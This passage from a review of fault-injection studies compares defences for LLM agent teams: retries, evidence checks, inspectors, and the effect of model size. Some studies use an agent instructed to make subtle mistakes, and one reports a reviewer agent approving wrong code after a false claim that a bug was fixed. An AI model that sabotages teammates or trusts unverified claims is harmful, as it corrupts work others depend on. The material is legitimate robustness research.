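Retries work well when the second attempt gets a good reply. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the agent using Llama 3.3, the number of timeout scenarios it passed rose from three to all ten. The number of denied-permission scenarios it passed rose just as much, which shows a limit of the experiment. *AgentCheck* changes only one tool call, so the retry gets the real reply, but in practice a denied permission usually lasts until someone changes the settings.

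Retries did not help with stale data, because the agent had no error to react to. It passed three or four of the ten stale-data scenarios whichever defence the researchers tried. Combining several defences helped with empty results, raising the number of scenarios passed from one to seven. Small changes may be noise, because the same agent with no defences passed one wrong-answer scenario in the main comparison and three in the baseline for this experiment.

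Zhou and colleagues tried two defences, which were also specialised. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised success from zero to 100% for those two faults but did little for bad evidence. Checking the evidence and then requesting a fresh copy raised success from 56% to 100% when part of a message was missing and from 50% to 100% when a message concerned the wrong item. On Reddit tasks, the check restored success to 78%, the same rate as without a fault.

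Asking for a fresh copy only when something looked wrong, rather than every time, saved two web requests per normal run, or 13% to 15%, without changing the success rate.

The check can also fix problems that don't show in the final result. In one set of tests, the flat team completed every disturbed task without the check, but in 97% of those runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence and the team completed the task through a second route. With the check, no agent accepted wrong evidence.

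Ordinary code can handle some message faults. Jia and colleagues duplicated messages, sent them in circles and delivered them to the wrong agents, and MetaGPT still kept over 93% of its successes. Its code discards duplicates and delivers to each agent only the messages relevant to its role. The heavy losses that Zhou and colleagues found came from faults that removed or altered the correct message, whereas MetaGPT still had it in these tests.

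Agents can check one another as well. Huang and colleagues tried telling each agent to challenge the others' work and adding an inspector that corrects messages. On a linear programming team using GPT-3.5, the scores were:

| Condition | No protection | Agents challenge one another | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Agent instructed to make mistakes | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
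| Mistakes inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Both protections recovered most of the loss, but reviewers were easy to mislead. In one example, a comment that a bug had been fixed led the other agent to approve code that was still wrong. An inspector is also better suited to finding mistakes in messages than to noticing missing work, which was the main problem in the sepsis task.

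*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes a method that gives more weight to messages from agents it rates as more credible. A mock agent that is confident and wrong would be a useful test, since the method may rate it highly.

### Do stronger models cope better?

The title of the MCP-Injector paper claims that larger models are not more fault-tolerant. The paper's evidence is a comparison of two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks and three kinds of agent software. When faults were injected, the larger model kept about the same share of its normal score as the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.37.

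That interval is consistent with a substantial effect in either direction. The models also scored almost the same without faults, 8.4 and 8.1 on completed runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would cope better. The larger model also encountered more faults, 4.6 per run compared with 3.9. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* therefore supports the narrower conclusion that this larger model showed no detectable advantage.

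Zhou and colleagues offer stronger evidence for lost and altered messages. On 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model fixed 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat team fixed 19% to 27%. This difference is plausible because using a better model doesn't restore a lost message.

A stronger model may help more against faults that an agent can notice. After Jia and colleagues inserted false statements into MetaGPT's work, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. In *AgentCheck*, agents passed between 13 and 29 bad-data scenarios, depending on the model. The "blind trust" fault was an exception, since GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely.

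How faithfully a model follows instructions also affects its behavior as a mock agent. When Huang and colleagues instructed an agent to make subtle mistakes, the average loss was 11 points with GPT-3.5 and 18 with GPT-4o. When they inserted mistakes directly, the losses were 12 points with GPT-3.5 and 11 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was apparently better at following the instruction to make mistakes, so a fair comparison of models should use the same mock agent for each.

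The software around the model may affect how well an agent handles faults, but the evidence is mixed. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, an agent that planned its calls in rounds lost more performance than one built with LangChain, but it also encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3. In *AgentCheck*, where each scenario contained one fault, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 scenarios with each of two kinds of agent software. The number of faults encountered could therefore account for part of the difference in the first experiment.

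### Evidence for combining planning and injection

None of these experiments placed mock agents in planner-generated workflows, and neither Seyedghorban and colleagues nor Hui and colleagues used a planner in their tools. The evidence therefore concerns individual parts of the method rather than the whole.

*Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, by Ezekiel and Lomuscio, combines automatic fault injection with a different formal method, model checking, which searches a formal model for states that break a rule. The work concerns agent systems that predate language models. A language-model agent may not behave as its formal model predicts, so a similar approach would still require running the real team.

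The timing results indirectly support using a planner. When one message was lost, the sequential team's success rate was either 91% or zero, depending on the stage, and a workflow identifies those stages before the test begins. But a person could also find them in a trace or a diagram. A direct test would give two testers the same team, the same faults and the same number of runs. One would use planner-generated workflows to decide where to inject the faults, and the other would choose places at random from past traces. Comparing the number of distinct, confirmed failures each tester found would show whether the planner was worth using.
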